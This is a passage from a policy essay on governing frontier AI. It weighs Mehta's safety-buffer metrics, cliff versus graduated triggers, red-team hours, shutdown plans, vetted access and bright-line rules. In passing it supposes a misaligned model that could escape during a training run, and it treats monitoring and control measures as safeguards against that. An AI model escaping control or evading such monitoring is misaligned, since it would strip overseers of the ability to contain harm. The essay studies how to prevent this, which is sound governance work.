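The second part of the plan sets "safety buffers". A developer must do more testing and accept tighter controls if its model could do more damage, has had less testing, or behaves less reliably under pressure. Mehta proposes a measure for each of these three factors.

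Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, on a similar scale, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is Model X, an imaginary research agent that about 400 of a developer's staff use. C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A is about 0.70 and R is about 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper figures, which give an ECAR of 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The developer could have avoided that tier by disclosing more, if the details had supported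 the lower estimates.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much effort experts have put into making the model misbehave:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

The independence and access weights can each be at most 1. Testers with full access to the model's internals get an access weight of 1, while those who can only send it prompts get 0.2.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
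|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Models in the top tier need 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The developer's own team would need almost 1,400 more hours to close the gap, whereas a fully independent team with full access would need only 412. This gives developers a good reason to give independent teams full access.

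The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Mehta doesn't give an exact formula. Model X scores 0.62, below the 0.75 that top-tier models need.

Because Model X falls short, its developer must restrict the model's network access, stop it from sending code to the company's automated build system, and give it no new users or tools. An independent team must evaluate the model before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

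The weakest part of this scheme is the relative scale for autonomy and reach. Suppose a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, and the coordinator scores autonomy in proportion. Model X's upper figure for A falls from 0.85 to 0.425, and its ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X then leaves the strictest tier even though it hasn't changed. The relative scale therefore works much like a competitor-adjustment clause, except that it takes effect automatically.

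The testing requirement could also leave developers waiting for the same outside testers, as they might after a joint pause. A coordinator would have to make sure there were enough testers before raising the requirement for everyone at once.

### Responding to a surge

Mehta wants requirements to tighten when the whole industry is advancing quickly. To measure this, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important developers. The index also includes two faster signals: developers crossing declared danger thresholds, and how fast scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta doesn't say how much weight each should get.

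The index would work like the credit-to-GDP gap in banking. The coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could still decide how much to tighten.

The faster signals matter more than Mehta suggests. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous, their relative scores wouldn't change, so total ECAR would rise only if they had also used more computing. The main part of the index could therefore miss the kind of shared advance it is meant to detect.

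Anthropic's policy also has a trigger based on the speed of progress, but its bar is much higher. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if the pace of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing each year and become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double that pace, they would make an 81-fold gain in one year, which would normally take two. Mehta's index could lead to tighter rules long before progress became that fast.

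A measure based on results over a past period is harder to manipulate, because a developer can't change its position much by delaying one result. But it also delays the response. Mehta therefore proposes setting the basic requirements from past measurements, covering weeks to a few quarters, and letting a failed test for dangerous abilities tighten them immediately. The test is a cliff trigger, so several developers could still hit it together.

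### Other plans for the whole industry

The idea of supervising AI like the financial system predates Mehta's paper. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) proposed a global scientific panel on AI and a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The United Nations now has such a panel, and its secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked countries to agree on common baselines for advanced AI and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants a global framework within a year.

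*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a method for setting thresholds that all companies could share. The method starts with specific scenarios, such as a kind of cyberattack, and estimates how much harm each would cause with and without AI. It then links the extra harm to something testers can measure, such as a benchmark score. For example, if a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%, it adds five expected deaths a year. Releasing the model only to a few trusted users would lower that figure, so the method can treat two equally capable models differently. Its weakness is that it depends on estimates of very rare events.

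Mehta would also put the strictest requirements on developers and computing providers whose failure would affect many others, as regulators do with the largest banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This would make it harder to escape a rule by splitting up a model or keeping it internal. But as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, a rule based on company size can also catch a big firm that is barely involved in advanced AI. The report suggests that if lawmakers use computing thresholds at all, they should use them as an easy first filter to find the developers that deserve a closer look.

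### One advance, five developers

All these plans must still specify how the response should grow with the danger. Suppose five developers' models score 44, 46, 47, 48 and 49 on a test of dangerous abilities. A new technique then spreads through the industry and adds 6 points to each score.

A cliff trigger requires a developer to stop all risky work at 50, while a graduated trigger requires it to cut that work by 5 percentage points for every point above 44.

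| Developer | Score before | Work allowed: cliff | Work allowed: graduated | Score after | Work allowed: cliff | Work allowed: graduated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 0% | 70% |
| B | 46 | 100% | 90% | 52 | 0% | 60% |
| C | 47 | 100% | 85% | 53 | 0% | 55% |
| D | 48 | 100% | 80% | 54 | 0% | 50% |
| E | 49 | 100% | 75% | 55 | 0% | 45% |
| Average | | 100% | 86% | | 0% | 56% |

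The cliff trigger stops all five developers at once. The graduated trigger cuts average activity from 86% to 56%, so it causes much less disruption.

A graduated trigger also makes small differences in scores matter less. If a test overstates E's original score by 2 points, the cliff trigger stops E completely, while the graduated trigger cuts its activity by 10 percentage points. A developer that scores exactly 50 can avoid the cliff trigger by finding some reason to take a point off its score, but under the graduated trigger the same deduction gains it only 5 percentage points of activity.

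However, the graduated trigger restrains four of the developers before anyone has reached 50. If work below 50 is safe, the industry gives up 14% of its activity with no safety benefit. After the advance, E has the most dangerous model and is still doing 45% of its risky work. It wouldn't have to stop completely until it scored 64.

That would be acceptable if 45% of the work carried 45% of the risk, but it may carry far more. A single training run could produce a model that escapes, and using fewer chips for the run would mostly delay the escape. It would make more sense for each step to add a different kind of protection, such as closer monitoring, then less network access, then a halt. Anthropic's policy suggests something similar for its threshold on automated research, with earlier, more easily measured thresholds that call for milder precautions.

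A regulator could also combine the two triggers by keeping the slope and adding a full stop at 55. After the advance, only E would have to stop, and average activity would be 47%. Another shared advance of 6 points would stop the other four together, but because they would already have cut back, average activity would drop suddenly from 47% to zero instead of from 100%. The regulator would have to calibrate both the slope and the stopping point, and could get either wrong.

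### Making a trigger safer to use

**Guided discretion** lets an official recognise a false alarm, or notice that five developers are about to stop for the same reason and that nobody has planned for it. But it causes delay and exposes decisions to lobbying and politics. Mehta worries that a government might use the system to punish developers it dislikes, which some people suspected in the June order against Anthropic. Proposed protections include legal limits on how officials can use developers' reports, a right to challenge decisions in court, and an expiry date for the system unless lawmakers renew it. Delay is harder to fix. One option is to tighten controls automatically in response to a test result but require an official to explain any decision to loosen them.

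**Varied tests.** Regulators could rely less on any one test by using two and matching the response to the number of alarms. Suppose each test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. One alarm would lead to extra monitoring, and two would lead to a halt.

| Type of model | No response | Extra monitoring | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4% | 32% | 64% |
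| Safe | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

Mistaken halts become very rare, but almost a third of dangerous models get only the milder response. The tests also cost more, and the benefit shrinks if they share blind spots. For finance, Meng and Chen suggest requiring firms to hold extra capital if their AI models are highly correlated with other firms' models. A safety regulator could similarly ask a developer for more testing if it relied on the same tests as everyone else.

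**Notice and wind-down periods.** When a developer withdraws a popular model, customers need time to move. In the earlier example, the model handles 40% of all requests, and its rivals have room for only another 12%. If the rivals can add capacity for 4% more each week, moving everyone without overloading them would take seven weeks. Attackers could also keep using the model during that time, and might rush to do so before it disappeared. The developer could block the dangerous use at once and wind down the rest slowly, but only if it had a reliable way to block that use. In June, officials doubted that dangerous use of Fable 5 could be reliably blocked.

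Mehta recommends that developers write shutdown plans in advance, like the "living wills" that explain how to close a failing bank safely. Before anyone has to turn a model off, writing a plan can reveal which customers and systems depend on it. Customers can prepare too. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (2026), has urged financial firms to make sure they can recover from disruption and that their critical suppliers are resilient.

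**Vetted access for defenders.** *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that frameworks mostly set out what developers must do as their models improve, and rarely specify who may use the resulting abilities. It proposes tiers of access, which could use the frameworks' tests and thresholds. A tier for defenders would let them keep working when a trigger restricts everyone else. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters against chemical and biological weapons.

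The danger is that attackers will steal an account or get through the vetting. If 10,000 organisations have access and attackers take over one account in a thousand each year, they gain the full tool through ten accounts a year. Developers could accept each other's vetting, so that a defender blocked by one company's filters could quickly switch to another company's model. But then one mistaken approval would give an attacker access to several models. A scheme would also need a fast emergency route for organisations that, like Hugging Face, hadn't joined before they were attacked.

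**Restart conditions.** A volatility limit loosens by itself because a falling market eventually calms down, but a model's abilities don't fade in the same way. The five developers in the example would still score at least 50 a month later, so they could never resume under a rule based only on scores. The condition for restarting has to depend on safeguards. In Mehta's example, Model X can't send code to the build system again until it passes an independent audit.

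If the conditions for resuming are set before an incident, it is harder for a company to declare itself ready whenever waiting becomes expensive. But the people who write them may not foresee what will go wrong, so a developer could meet every condition without fixing the fault.

**Joint exercises.** Mehta proposes that developers and officials rehearse their responses to a stolen model, a compromised training system, and a sudden advance at several companies. An exercise could reveal a flaw that no single company's plan would show, such as five developers all relying on the same outside team to check their models.

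Companies have begun rehearsing, but for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for this reaction, and that their plans focus mainly on educating members of Congress. Nothing suggests that they practise together. Joint exercises take up the time of the people best able to prevent an incident, and they expose each company's weaknesses to its rivals. A government that hosted the exercises could limit what the companies learned about each other and reduce the antitrust risk.

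### Can AI safeguards work like a bank's buffer?

The most serious mismatch between bank regulation and AI safety is that capital buffers exist to absorb losses, while AI safeguards exist to prevent harm. Regulators let banks use their buffers in a crisis for that reason. If criminals were using AI to attack hospitals and developers responded by weakening their filters, the attacks would probably get worse.

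Mehta suggests relaxing requirements when AI is advancing slowly, not during an emergency. But models can be dangerous even when progress is slow. Suppose developers' scores rise by 6 points in one quarter, to 55, and by 1 point in the next, to 56. A rule that responds to speed would loosen its requirements in the second quarter, even though the models would be more dangerous than before.

Part of Mehta's argument for relaxing safety rules is that rules that visibly loosen as well as tighten are more likely to survive a change of government. That may be true, but regulators could relax some requirements without reducing protection. They might require an audit every six months instead of every two months, while keeping the filters and security that a model needs given its abilities.

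Safety triggers would also need to measure danger against a fixed standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. Mehta's relative scale for autonomy is a shifting baseline, and periodically loosening safeguards would add to the problem.

Spare capacity is what developers can safely draw down in a crisis. A developer could train extra staff in security and give them other work until it needs them. It could also reserve a tenth of its computing power for jobs that it can stop at any moment. In an emergency, it could use that computing power to monitor its models more closely or to serve customers who had lost access to another company's model. This would be closer to a bank's buffer, because the developer would pay for it in normal times and use it in a crisis. Spare capacity would be expensive, and a developer racing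 its rivals would be tempted to use the reserved computing power for ordinary training.

Developers should still loosen some safeguards for particular people, which they can do without loosening them for everyone else. For example, Hugging Face's investigators needed help with real attack code during an attack, and giving them that help would have reduced the danger.

### The case for bright lines

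A bright line forbids something whatever the circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that supporters of such lines for AI draw on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as too serious to manage. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

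Bright lines are easier to check than graduated triggers. In the five-developer example, an inspector could tell fairly easily whether developer C had shut down its risky training. It would be much harder to tell whether C was doing 55% of that training, as the rule allowed, or 70%. This matters because developers are more willing to stop when they can see that their rivals have stopped too.

A clear threshold is also harder to evade than a flexible rule, under which a company that wants to continue can argue that its model is an exception. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, thresholds are one of the few ways a company may be willing to refuse a release. They can also make companies prepare. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, credits the old thresholds with making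 Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for weapons-related purposes.

But Karnofsky also says that a strict threshold can bias the judgment of whether a model has crossed it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally, which would have been seriously harmful to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

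It may also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. Its quick tests were too easy for its models, and by the time slower studies had finished, newer models were available. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says the ambiguity weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.

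*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found researchers divided over red lines for AI that automates AI research. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another pointed out that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can pass the benchmark without being dangerous. Five researchers preferred reporting and transparency to fixed thresholds, which they thought might stop harmless progress or look silly within a few years.

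However, reporting alone may not have the same effect. GovAI argues that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and that admitting high risk in a report while defending a release wouldn't cause the same reaction.

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI held back work on Astra under such a rule. The pause was partial and lasted only weeks, and OpenAI was also dealing with a break-in, so the prediction wasn't clearly wrong. But the rule had some effect, even though OpenAI had set it for itself.

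Some of these problems are smaller if a red line forbids an action instead of an ability. The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends that red lines cover behaviour that people can define and measure, and that is obviously unacceptable and forbidden everywhere. The rule "No model may take hacking tests on a computer with an open internet connection" mostly fits that description. An inspector can check the connection without deciding how capable the model is, and a developer can comply without halting its other work. If every developer obeyed the rule on the same day, they would lose little, and none would make the others less safe.

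Such a rule can't cover a danger nobody has thought of, and it wouldn't stop a developer from training a model too dangerous to keep. To prevent that, regulators would still need thresholds based on a model's abilities, with a full halt at the highest level and milder steps at lower ones.
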